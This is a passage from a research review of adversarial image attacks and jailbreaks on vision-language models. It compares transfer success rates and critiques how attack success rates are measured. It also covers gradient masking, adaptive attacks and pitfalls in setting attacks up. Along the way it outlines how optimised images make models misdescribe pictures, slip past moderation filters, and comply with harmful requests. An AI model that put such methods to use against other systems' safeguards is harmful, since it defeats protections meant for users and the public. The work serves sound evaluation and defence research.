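Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three CLIP encoders and allowed each pixel value to change by up to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Their main addition was to compare randomly chosen parts of the photograph, instead of always the whole, with the chosen picture. To measure the success rate, they had a language model rate the similarity of the target model's descriptions of the two pictures from 0 to 1, and counted an attack as successful if the score was above 0.3. As a stricter check, they counted how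 many hand-picked keywords for the chosen picture appeared in the description of the altered photograph.

| Target model | Success rate | At least half of the keywords | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 54% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 18% | 3% |

The main results include no success rate for unaltered photographs. But AttackVLM, an older attack with the same limit on the permitted change, succeeded at most 2% of the time on these three models, so chance resemblance can explain very little of the 95%. Lowering that limit from 8 to 4 cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 82% to 26%.

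Li and colleagues also found a sign of overfitting. When they compared only whole pictures, the altered photograph came closest to the chosen picture on the surrogates but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models. When Cui and colleagues removed their constraints, their attack also did better on the surrogates and worse on other models.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, repeated this comparison on newer models, including many with open weights. They used the same three CLIP encoders and the same limit of 16, but raised the similarity threshold to 0.5. Earlier attacks rely on the last layer of each encoder. Nie and colleagues compared how different models represent the same pictures and found that the closest matches between a surrogate and a target were often a few layers before it. Their attack therefore uses several late layers, randomly varies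 the encoders during optimisation, and penalises images that suit one encoder much better than another.

They tested 24 models with 1,000 pairs of pictures. These are some of the results:

| Target model | Weights | Attack by Li and colleagues | Attack by Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | open | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 49.5% | 79.7% |
| GLM-4.6V | open | 52.2% | 84.7% |
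| Llama 4 Maverick | open | 55.8% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 3 | open | 26.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 29.1% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 42.8% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | closed | 38.2% | 80.9% |

This is probably the cleanest evidence that better attacks can produce transfer. Only the optimisation differs between the two columns; the surrogates, the limit on pixel changes, the targets and the scoring are the same. Testing GPT-5.4 with the older attack alone would have made it look much more robust than it is. It would also have exaggerated the gap between models, since GPT-5.4 looks far more robust than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under the older attack but only slightly more robust under the newer one.

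Nie and colleagues give no rate for unaltered photographs in this test either, but the weakest of the older attacks averaged 0.6% on the ten leading commercial models they tested. They do report results for unaltered pictures on two other tasks. On questions about the content of a photograph, six models averaged 60.7% accuracy with the original and 16.1% with the altered version. In a moderation test, GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 9.1% after it, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably protect the models. On GPT-5.5, the misdescription attack succeeded 64% of the time without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

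### From misdescriptions to jailbreaks

None of this directly refutes Schaeffer and colleagues, who tested jailbreaks. An attack can make a VLM misdescribe a picture without making its language model malfunction. In one example from Nie and colleagues, the original photograph shows a motorboat and the chosen picture shows sheep. Several models described sheep inside a Yamaha vehicle or boat, which is a fairly sensible description of the two pictures combined. Competent VLMs need to represent sheep well enough to name them, and their encoders often learned from similar pictures and captions. There is no comparable reason for models to share an image pattern that makes them answer requests they would otherwise refuse. This may be why jailbreaks failed to transfer even between VLMs with the same vision encoder. A perturbation that only has to change the encoder's output should transfer easily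 between such models.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Nie and colleagues optimised a separate image for each pair of pictures, which takes about four minutes, and each image has to convey only one scene. A universal jailbreak has to work for hundreds of requests that the attacker did not optimise it on. Cui and colleagues themselves treat attacks on image recognition as a separate line of work.

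Those who expect better attacks to succeed have two good replies. First, misdescription can be a safety failure in its own right, as the moderation test shows. Someone who wants a violent picture to pass a filter doesn't need to jailbreak the model behind it. Second, better attacks have overturned similar results before. Misdescription attacks on commercial models also used to fail almost completely, which researchers could have taken as evidence of robustness. Better optimisation on similar surrogates then raised success from a few per cent to around 80%. Wang and colleagues achieved a similar reversal for jailbreaks of fine-tuned models, with some help from the text prompt, and Cui and colleagues did so for open-weight models from other developers.

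The precedent is a good reason not to treat a failed transfer attack as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker reason to expect that jailbreaks will transfer to the largest models as attacks improve. Attacks built with three CLIP encoders, all far smaller than GPT-5.4, made it misdescribe most pictures, so a gap in size does not prevent transfer in general. If Cui and colleagues are right that size explains their failure on GPT-5, it must matter for jailbreaks in a way that it doesn't for misdescriptions. It seems at least as likely that large models from different developers learn to represent pictures in similar ways but have different weaknesses in their refusals.

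## The view that published success rates cannot be compared

Schaeffer and colleagues found almost no transfer and Cui and colleagues later reported an average of 52%, but this isn't necessarily progress because the two studies measured different things. Schaeffer and colleagues averaged ratings, while Cui and colleagues counted successes, and the studies used different judges, target models and accompanying text.

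A third group of researchers sees this problem throughout the literature on attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They ask when a difference between two ASRs supports the conclusion that one model is safer than another, or that one attack works better. Their examples are text jailbreaks, and they set aside attacks that rely on access to a model's weights, which would need a different setup. But their reasoning extends fairly easily to optimised images, because an image is another input an attacker can add to a request.

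### What a success rate estimates

An attack success rate (ASR) measures what happened on the requests used in one test. A claim that one model is safer than another also covers requests that nobody tested. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the estimand, which they define through a threat model with three parts. The success criterion s is 1 if a response actually succeeds for the attacker and 0 otherwise. The distribution D specifies which requests matter and how often each one comes up. The conditions C cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources.

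Let M(r, x) be the response of model M to request r with image x. For an attacker who has one image and takes one response per request, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(M(r, x), r) = 1 ], with r drawn at random from D

and the measured rate on n test requests is

ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ J(M(rᵢ, x), rᵢ)

So α is the chance that the attack truly succeeds on a new request. To measure it, researchers replace the true criterion s with a judge J and the distribution D with a list of n requests.

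Two attack success rates (ASRs) are comparable if they meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the quantities they are meant to estimate are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each ASR measures its quantity well. Coherence can fail even with a perfect judge and unlimited test requests. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one, a mismatch that enrolling more patients would not fix.

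Direct and transfer attacks have different estimands. Let x_A be an image optimised on model A, and x_B an image optimised on model B. Then

direct attack on B: Pr[ s(B(r, x_B), r) = 1 ]

transfer from A to B: Pr[ s(B(r, x_A), r) = 1 ]

A direct attack on model B and an attack transferred to B from model A both give a success rate on B, but the transfer rate also depends on A. Suppose a direct attack on B succeeds 70% of the time, and an attack transferred from A to a third model, C, succeeds 10% of the time. C may be more robust than B, or A may be a poor surrogate for C.

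### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues take their main example from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. The first was GCG, the best-known gradient attack on text, which ran for 500 steps on each request to find a string of text. Their own method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They reported an ASR of 0.31 for GCG and 0.89 for theirs.

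For GCG, they generated one response per request. For their own method, they generated eight responses with each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. The GCG figure is therefore a one-shot rate, while the figure for their own method is in effect a best-of-many rate, the share of requests on which at least one of 392 responses succeeded.

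If each response succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K responses is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so a method that works once in a hundred tries would score about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also counts GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

They also reran the experiment on 100 requests and measured both rates. On a single response, the success rate stayed at about 0.2 for almost every setting. That is below GCG's 0.31, so the ranking might well reverse in a single-response comparison, although the two numbers come from separate runs.

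Converting a one-shot rate into a best-of-many rate requires knowing how success varies between requests. Suppose that in one setting 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, while in another every request succeeds one time in five. Both settings have a one-shot rate of 20%. With 49 responses per request, the first still scores 20% and the second almost 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a shift in this direction when they raised the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. The average success rate stayed much the same, but more requests had at least a small chance of success.

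Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this into a formula. Under their model of how success varies, the share of requests on which an attack has not succeeded after N tries falls roughly as N to the power of −b. The exponent b is small when many requests have almost no chance of success. With b = 0.4, ten times as many tries reduce that share to about 40% of its previous level. Two attacks can have different exponents, so which one succeeds more often can depend on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1 mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth.

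Attacks with several versions add more ways to count. The table shows four estimands that could all appear in a paper as the attack success rate:

| What counts as success | In symbols | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| One response to one image | Pr[ s(M(r, x), r) = 1 ] | How often does this image work the first time? |
| Any of K responses to one image | Pr[ maxₖ s(Mₖ(r, x), r) = 1 ] | How often does at least one of K tries work? |
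| Any image from a set X | Pr[ max over X of s(M(r, x), r) = 1 ] | For how many requests does some image work? |
| The best single image from X | max over X of Pr[ s(M(r, x), r) = 1 ] | How well does the best image do across all requests? |

The last two are easy to confuse, and the gap between them can be large. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, ran 36 versions of a text attack that encodes requests in a cipher, on the same 100 requests each time:

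| Model | Average version | Best version | Any version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

A paper could report any of the three columns as its headline number. Part of the difference between the last two may come from the number of tries alone, since each request gets 36 tries in the last column.

Multimodal studies also count successes differently. Lin and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 100 images worked. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) counts an attack on a VLM as successful if any of three runs produced a harmful response, which would turn a 10% chance of success per run into a 27% chance overall.

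None of these counts is wrong in itself. Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot can ask again, so a best-of-many rate describes that threat better. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that, among requests that a model complied with at least once, the median expected number of tries before it first complied was two. Someone who hides an image on a web page for another person's assistant to read may get only one response, so the one-shot rate matters more in that case.

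### The resampling baseline

If repeated tries alone raise the success rate, a sophisticated attack has to beat repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 requests from a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, who compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each method about 50 tries per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, 31% of the unmodified requests succeeded on that one try.

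Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same unmodified requests to this model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had a published rate of 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. They caution that the 83% and the 88% are not directly comparable because different judges scored the responses, although they expect the two judges to agree in most cases.

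The 83% may also be inflated, because a temperature of 2.0 is far above normal settings and a model can produce garbled text that a judge scores as compliance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on the same model at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software used. The researchers sent 50 AdvBench requests 100 times each. With one response per request, the model complied with none. With 100, a judge that graded specificity and persuasiveness found at least one success for 50% of requests, an informal check by hand found about 42%, and a judge that only looked for refusal phrases found 100%. The effect of repetition is therefore real, but probably smaller than the 83% suggests.

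Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the number of responses allowed per request can reverse a ranking. On the Vicuna model, an attack that rewrites the request scored 64% with up to 25 responses, while one that wraps the request in a story scored 32% with a single response. When they allowed each attack at most five responses, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and the story attack rose to 66%. The new limit also reduced how many separate searches the rewriting attack ran, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change.

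They recommend reporting results for unmodified requests, using the same settings and number of responses as the attack, alongside the usual single-try baseline. For image attacks, this would mean giving ordinary photographs as many tries as the optimised images. Lin and colleagues' best-of-100 results would need a baseline with 100 tries per request.

### Test requests that break no rule

The 31% baseline on Llama 2 7B Chat is surprisingly high, because nobody was attacking the model and it was one of the safest in the study by Chu and colleagues. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests and found that many were not harmful, which helps explain the high baseline. Under adult content, for example, one request asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. In some categories, baselines reached 80% to 94%.

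They examined the ten requests on political activities most closely and compared them with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying would clearly break the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Several only ask whether the model can do something. Chu and colleagues had concluded that jailbreaks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in this category, despite OpenAI's ban. That conclusion doesn't follow if most answers didn't clearly break the policy. Llama 3 refused the one request where complying would clearly have broken it.

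This is a failure of validity, because the test requests don't represent the distribution D that the claim is about. It also affects the resampling result, since Chouldechova and colleagues used the same 160 requests, and some of the successes they counted must be answers that a safe model could give.

Benchmarks for VLMs have similar problems. *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) uses different success criteria across its 13 scenarios. In most, a response is unsafe if it contains harmful content. In specialised fields such as law and health, the model should also say that it isn't certified to give professional advice and include a risk warning. A sensible answer about a lease could therefore count as a successful attack if it lacked the disclaimer.

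Researchers also use different parts of MM-SafetyBench. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) excludes five scenarios, including legal, financial and health advice, because attacks rarely succeed on them, so it uses only 972 of the 1,680 text-image pairs. If an attack worked on 50% of those pairs and 10% of the excluded ones, it would score 50% on the reduced set and 33% on the full one. Cui and colleagues used the full set, so their results can't be compared with results on the reduced set.

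Comparisons between categories have the same weakness. A higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech may only mean that the adult-content requests were easier. Even with good requests, a judge that makes more mistakes on one model's responses than on another's can make two equally safe models look different.

### Replies to the critique

In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) make a related argument from an engineering perspective. They divide safety evaluation into three stages (datasets, algorithms and evaluation) and find noise and bias in each. They also set out several objections to their own position.

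One reply is that red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weaknesses, doesn't need rates, because a single harmful response proves that the model can produce it. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt such work from their argument. Similarly, one image that clearly jailbreaks an unrelated model would prove that such transfer is possible. But it would not show how often transfer happens, so it would not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who claim only that transfer is rare.

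Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, accepts the critique but denies that it makes safety tests nearly worthless, since their value depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a model gives no harmful response to 520 independent requests. This result favours a harm rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but it favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. In the second comparison, a single harmful response would be stronger evidence for the higher rate than the 520 harmless responses are for the lower one.

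Kaur also points out that an attack that succeeds equally often on safe and unsafe models can't be used to distinguish them, however high its ASR. For the same reason, the white-box results of Schaeffer and colleagues could not be used to rank models.

Beyer and colleagues also grant that a large effect can show up in a small or noisy test. This is a good defence against random error, but it doesn't help when the estimands differ, because a mismatch can itself produce a large effect. The 58-point gap between 0.89 and 0.31, for example, doesn't show which method is better.

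Small datasets also let laboratories with less money take part. With default settings, GCG needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request, so a rule that every study must use thousands of requests would exclude many researchers. Beyer and colleagues answer that if every study picks its own small set, later researchers have to rerun all the older attacks to compare them. Even a poorer laboratory can state how many responses it counted and give its baseline the same number with little extra computation.

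The most ambitious reply is that machine learning has progressed for years with flawed metrics. Image generation, for example, improved rapidly even though researchers criticised its standard measures as biased. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) offers a reason from image classification. Models that rank higher on the ImageNet benchmark also tend to do better on other benchmarks, even though a model's exact ImageNet score is a poor guide to its error rate elsewhere.

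This comfort probably does not extend to attacks on VLMs. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) notes that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data, which isn't true of VLMs from different developers. In the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, the rankings of attacks reversed when the number of tries changed. Researchers can still improve attacks under these conditions, but better attacks do not show which model is safest.

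### Which comparisons survive

The critique is strongest against comparisons between papers. It also rules out some comparisons within a paper, such as a best-of-many attack against a one-shot baseline. It leaves standing comparisons that hold the requests, the judge and the number of tries fixed and change only the thing in question, as long as the judge is about equally reliable on both sides. Applied to the studies of image attacks, this gives quite different verdicts:

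| Comparison | What else differs | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues' scores on near-copies of the surrogate (40% to 60%) with Cui and colleagues' average on other developers' models and newer Qwen models (52%) | Scoring, judge, requests, models and text | Not comparable |
| Lin and colleagues' 26% on LLaVA 1.6 with Cui and colleagues' 93% on the same model | Attack, judge, requests and text | Not comparable |
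| Chen and colleagues' rates with and without an optimised image on the same model | Nothing by design | Stands |
| Nie and colleagues' attack with the older attack by Li and colleagues on GPT-5.4 | Nothing but the optimisation | Stands |
| Cui and colleagues' attack with an older one on the same five models (52% and 5%) | Both attacks also change the text | Stands for the whole attacks, not for the images alone |

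The main findings on both sides of the transfer dispute rest largely on comparisons within a single study, which the critique does not rule out. Schaeffer and colleagues compared surrogates with targets under one scoring scheme, and Cui and colleagues removed parts of their attack one at a time while keeping the targets the same. The critique does mean that readers cannot settle the dispute by comparing the two sets of percentages.

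Using the same procedure everywhere would not always make results comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that leaks into a newer model's training data and so no longer measures the same thing in the old and new models. Conversely, different procedures can measure the same quantity. A test of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French, but the results can be comparable if both versions apply the same definition of toxicity.

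## Whether the white-box attack was strong enough

A comparison can mislead if the attack works badly on one of the models, even when the requests, the judge and the number of tries are held fixed. An attack gives only a lower bound on a model's vulnerability, because a better attack may exist. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests on model A and 60% on model B. A better attack might reach 90% on A and 65% on B, which would reverse the ranking. A low white-box success rate can therefore mean a robust model or a weak attack. This problem arises whenever some models resist the attack. It didn't arise in the tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, where the attack succeeded on every model.

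### How defences of image classifiers failed

Research on image classifiers went through years of this confusion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from one year of a leading conference, all of which had seemed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven of them relied on gradient masking, where the model gives an attack no useful gradient to follow. Slightly altered pictures still fool such a classifier, but gradient descent can't find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

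They found three causes, each with a workaround. Some defences include a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. The attacker runs the real computation forwards and uses a smooth approximation only when working backwards. Other defences add randomness, so a single gradient points in a misleading direction, and the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. The rest pass the picture through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes, and the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable.

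Researchers call an attack tailored to a particular defence in this way an adaptive attack. A single working attack refutes a defence, so its designer has to show that no attack works. Adversarial training, in which Madry and colleagues trained the classifier on attacked pictures, held up best of the nine defences. The classifier still labelled 47% of attacked pictures correctly when the attack could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels on the scale from 0 to 255.

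Gradient masking can also happen by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace one case to the usual loss. If zᵢ is the classifier's score for class i, pᵢ is the probability it assigns to that class and y is the correct class, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ · ∇zᵢ, summed over the other classes

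When the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0. Both terms are then nearly zero, and the computer may round them to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant makes a classifier more certain without changing its decisions, so the scaled classifier can look more robust than the original.

Attacks that push a VLM away from a correct description can fail in the same way. Jailbreaks are less prone to this problem because they raise the probability of a response that is very unlikely at first, so p_y starts near 0 and the first term stays large.

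Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test with no settings to tune. Three are white-box, and the fourth only queries the model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than reported for all but two of the more than 50 classifiers tested, which came from 35 papers, and the difference exceeded 10% for 13 models. The choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across 43 models, the best ordinary attack left an average accuracy of 54.84% with the usual loss and 50.47% with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the model's scores. Automatic step sizes lowered the second figure to 48.53%.

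Jailbreak attacks on language models have no available loss for which a lower value guarantees more success, because the target text is only a proxy for compliance. Attacks on classifiers can use such a loss, called a consistent loss. Beyer and colleagues credit much of the lasting progress on classifiers to adaptive attacks that use one, citing a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues.

Beyer and colleagues also describe R2D2, a language model trained against GCG, the gradient attack on text. R2D2 is fairly robust to other attacks that aim for the same target texts, but it remains vulnerable to one in which a second language model rewrites the request. A study that used only GCG would therefore overestimate its robustness.

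### Checks for a weak attack

Carlini and other researchers turned these failures into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which overlaps with the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. The main checks are simple enough to run on a VLM:

| Check | Result to expect from a strong attack |
|---|---|
| Double the number of steps, and restart from other random images | Success hardly rises |
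| Plot the loss and the success rate at each step | Both level off |
| Allow larger pixel changes | Success rises or stays the same |
| Remove the limit on pixel changes | Success reaches 100% |
| Try random noise and attacks without gradients | They succeed less often than the gradient attack |
| Transfer images from a similar undefended model | They succeed less often than the white-box attack |
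| Attack the same model without its defence | The attack succeeds |

The first check can be falsely reassuring. Croce and Hein found that the loss often levels off after a few steps because the step size is wrong, and more steps then don't help. The number of steps is therefore a misleading measure of an attack's strength, and researchers should vary the step size too.

Checking that an unbounded attack succeeds 100% of the time is less conclusive for jailbreaks. An unbounded misdescription attack can always replace the whole picture, so one that fails must be a poor attack. But there may be no image that makes a given model comply with a harmful request. A model that ignored pictures when deciding whether to refuse, for example, would be immune. For jailbreaks, an unbounded success rate below 100% is only a reason to look further, and testing the attack on an undefended version of the same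 model is more informative.

The checklist comes with a warning that its items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could pass every item, and adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not pass them all.

### Text attacks failed where image attacks succeeded

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues faced the same ambiguity with language models in 2023. They tried two of the best text attacks of the time on Vicuna, a version of Llama fine-tuned to avoid toxic output. The attacks could control up to 30 tokens of the user's message, but the better one made Vicuna produce a chosen toxic phrase in at most 8% of cases.

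To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attacks were weak, they built test cases that were certain to have a solution. They put a huge number of short token strings in front of passages from Wikipedia and recorded which word the small language model GPT-2 produced next. For each test case, they then picked a next word that GPT-2 normally produces about once in a million times but that at least one of the strings had produced. An attack passed if it found any string that made GPT-2 produce that word.

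The better attack passed 11.1% of these tests and the other 3.1%. Even when they could choose ten times as many tokens, they passed only 30.6% and 9.5%. If an attack misses most of the solutions known to exist, its failure on Vicuna is very weak evidence that Vicuna is robust.

Attacks through images removed most of the doubt about whether the white-box attack was strong enough. Carlini and colleagues attacked LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, starting from random pixels and allowing at most 500 steps. They reached 100% success on all four, though success only required a chosen toxic word to appear somewhere in the response. MiniGPT-4 is the most informative case because its language model is Vicuna with frozen parameters, so the same language model that had mostly withstood the text attacks failed every time when attacked through the image.

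They concluded that better text attacks would probably work as well, and this has held up. GCG appeared the same year, and Beyer and colleagues later used it to jailbreak Llama 2 on 91% of requests, counting an attack as successful if it worked at any step.

However, success rates can't rank the models if they are all 100%. The 2019 checklist instead recommends reporting how far an unbounded attack had to move the pixels. In the tests by Carlini and colleagues, the average distance from the starting image was 0.86 for LLaVA, 2.51 and 2.71 for the two versions of MiniGPT-4, and 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the others' averages are only about three to four and a half times LLaVA's.

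Even that factor is uncertain. The attack stopped at its first success instead of searching for the smallest change that would work, so the distances partly reflect its step size. This kind of distance also grows with the number of pixels, so it can be compared only between models that receive images of the same size.

### A tokeniser that blocks the gradient

Meta's Chameleon models are the clearest multimodal case of gradient masking, although Meta did not design them as a defence. Their image tokeniser includes a rounding step that makes ordinary image attacks fail, so a researcher who ran one might wrongly conclude that the model was robust.

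Rando and colleagues got around this by training a small network to imitate the tokeniser smoothly. In one version, the network's output goes straight into the language model as vectors. In the other, it is a weighted mixture of tokens. They optimised a separate image for each of 80 requests and measured success both through the imitation and through the real tokeniser:

| Version of the imitation | Success through the imitation | Success through the real tokeniser |
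|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 70.0% | 0.0% |
| Mixture of tokens | 71.3% | 47.5% |

The first column applies to someone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model with the imitation in place, and the second to someone who sends the image to an unmodified copy. Rando and colleagues' best universal image worked on 72.5% of new requests, but it came from the vector version, so that rate probably applies only to a modified copy. Someone who can modify the model also has simpler options, such as removing the direction in its internal activity that is associated with refusal. This succeeded on 81.3% of the same requests without any adversarial image.

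The zero in the table fits what Athalye and colleagues found on classifiers. Using an approximation in both the forward and backward passes worked far less well for them than using it only in the backward pass, and sometimes didn't work at all. Using the real tokeniser in the forward pass might therefore raise the 47.5%.

The result also depended heavily on one setting, which controls how strongly the imitation favours a single token. If it favours one too strongly, the gradients for all other tokens vanish, much as they do for an overconfident classifier. Across the six values that Rando and colleagues tried, the success rate ranged from 12.9% to 71.3% through the imitation and from 0% to 47.5% through the real tokeniser. At two of the six values, no image worked on the unmodified model.

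Rando and colleagues then attacked a version of the smaller Chameleon model protected by Circuit Breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it begins to produce harmful text. Images optimised separately for each request now succeeded on 0.0% or 3.8% of the 80 requests (at most three), while a single image optimised on 20 other requests succeeded on 10.0% (eight). The separate attacks could have used that same image, so they must have missed jailbreaks that exist. The defence may still help a lot, but 3.8% underestimates how often an attacker can succeed.

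The images did not transfer. On the larger Chameleon model, the success rate was 0.0% with or without an image. On LLaVA 1.6, it was 8.8% without an image and 10.0% with one, a difference of one request out of 80. The best GCG text strings did better, reaching 6.3% on the larger Chameleon and 41.3% on LLaVA 1.6.

Rando and colleagues take this as evidence that image jailbreaks rarely transfer, but it is weaker than it seems. The vector images failed even on their own surrogate once they had to pass through its real tokeniser, so there was little reason to expect them to work on another model. The mixture images are a fairer test, and they didn't transfer either.

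### How small settings change the result

An attack can also be weak because of details that papers often leave out. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the same 100 requests and 250 steps each time. They changed only settings on which competent researchers might differ, including the chat template, which is the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins, and the token filter, which removes strings that a user could not type.

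| Chat template | Token filter | Numerical precision | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face default | Strict | 16-bit | 0.85 |
| Meta's recommendation | Standard | 16-bit | 0.78 |
| Meta's recommendation | Strict | 16-bit | 0.77 |
| Meta's recommendation | Strict, with unusual characters allowed | 16-bit | 0.73 |
| Meta's recommendation | Strict | 8-bit | 0.71 |
| No system message | Strict | 16-bit | 0.47 |

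With 100 requests, differences of a few points could be chance, but the drop to 0.47 is too large for that. It comes from leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede the conversation. Two papers could therefore report 0.47 and 0.85 for the same model, attack and requests.

A single whitespace token had a similar effect on Llama 2. The model begins each response with this token, so the attack's target text has to include it. Omitting it caused no error message but lowered GCG's success rate after 250 steps from 91% of requests to 63%, because the optimisation also had to suppress a token that the model was very likely to produce.

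The wording of the target can favour some models too. Most benchmarks use targets that begin with the same few words of agreement. Beyer and colleagues gave several models a harmless request and measured each model's loss on such an opening, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce it. The loss varied widely between models and was extremely high for several trained specifically for safety, including one with Circuit Breakers. These models may be more resistant to the standard opening than to harmful requests. A fairer comparison would word the target the way each model normally responds.

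These are all text attacks, so they show how large such effects can be but don't measure their size for images. Image attacks need the same chat template and target text, and they add several processing steps where similar mistakes can happen.

Normalisation is easy to get wrong. Before a picture reaches the encoder, the software subtracts an average from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, which for CLIP is about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a researcher applies a limit of 8 levels after this division instead of before it, the pixels can change by only about 2 levels (0.27 × 8). The model will then look more robust than one tested with the correct limit.

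The software also resizes pictures to the encoder's input dimensions, and libraries differ slightly in how they do this. Many newer VLMs cut a large picture into tiles and add a small overview of the whole. An attack that skips the tiling computes gradients for a different model from the one people run.

Saving the image can also weaken the attack. The optimisation works with fractional pixel values, but ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding changes each value by at most half a level, and many adversarial images will still work afterwards, but compression can change the values much more. A researcher can catch most of these problems by saving the finished image, loading it through the model's normal software and measuring success again. Rando and colleagues did something similar when they switched back to the real tokeniser, and the success rate of one of their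 two methods fell from 70% to zero.

Audio attacks need the same test. Carlini and colleagues expected audio inputs to bring new vulnerabilities. Many audio models first convert a recording to a fixed sampling rate and then to a spectrogram, which shows loudness by pitch and time. An attack that leaves out one of these steps, or doesn't survive saving and playback, can make an audio model look robust for reasons unrelated to its training.

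### Equal attack budgets

A fair comparison also has to control how much computation each attack uses. The number of steps is a poor measure of this because the computation per step varies between attacks. In Rando and colleagues' tests, a successful image and a successful GCG string both took about 100 steps. But an image step needs one forward and one backward pass over 1,024 image tokens, while a GCG step needs 512 forward passes and one backward pass over 20 text tokens. Counting a backward pass as three forward passes, they estimated that the image attack added about 400,000 units of computation and the text attack 1.06 million. The image attack used less computation even though it optimised about 50 times as many tokens.

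Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either by how often they succeed with the same computational budget or by how much computation they need to reach the same success rate. If both the budget and the success rate differ, the comparison usually means little, unless one attack is better on every measure. They list several units for measuring the budget, including queries per success, time on the same hardware, money and the number of arithmetic operations.

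A curve of success against computation is more informative than a single point on it. Researchers often run GCG for its full default number of steps, which makes it look computationally demanding, but Beyer and colleagues found that it reaches substantial success rates with far fewer. If the curves for two attacks cross, one attack is better with little computation and the other with more, and readers can't see this when a paper reports only the end of each curve.

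The same curves are also useful for comparing models. If an attack eventually breaks two models on every request but needs ten times as much computation to break one of them, that model is harder to break in a way the final success rates don't show.

Equal budgets suit a comparison of how much effort an attack takes, but a claim about a model's worst case calls for the strongest attack anyone can find for that model, even if it takes more effort than for another. In that case, the researcher should keep raising the budget on each model until the attack's success rate levels off.

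Tuning should count towards the budget too. If Rando and colleagues had tuned their most sensitive setting on one model and reused it on another, the second model might have looked several times more robust for that reason alone.

### Comparing defended vision encoders

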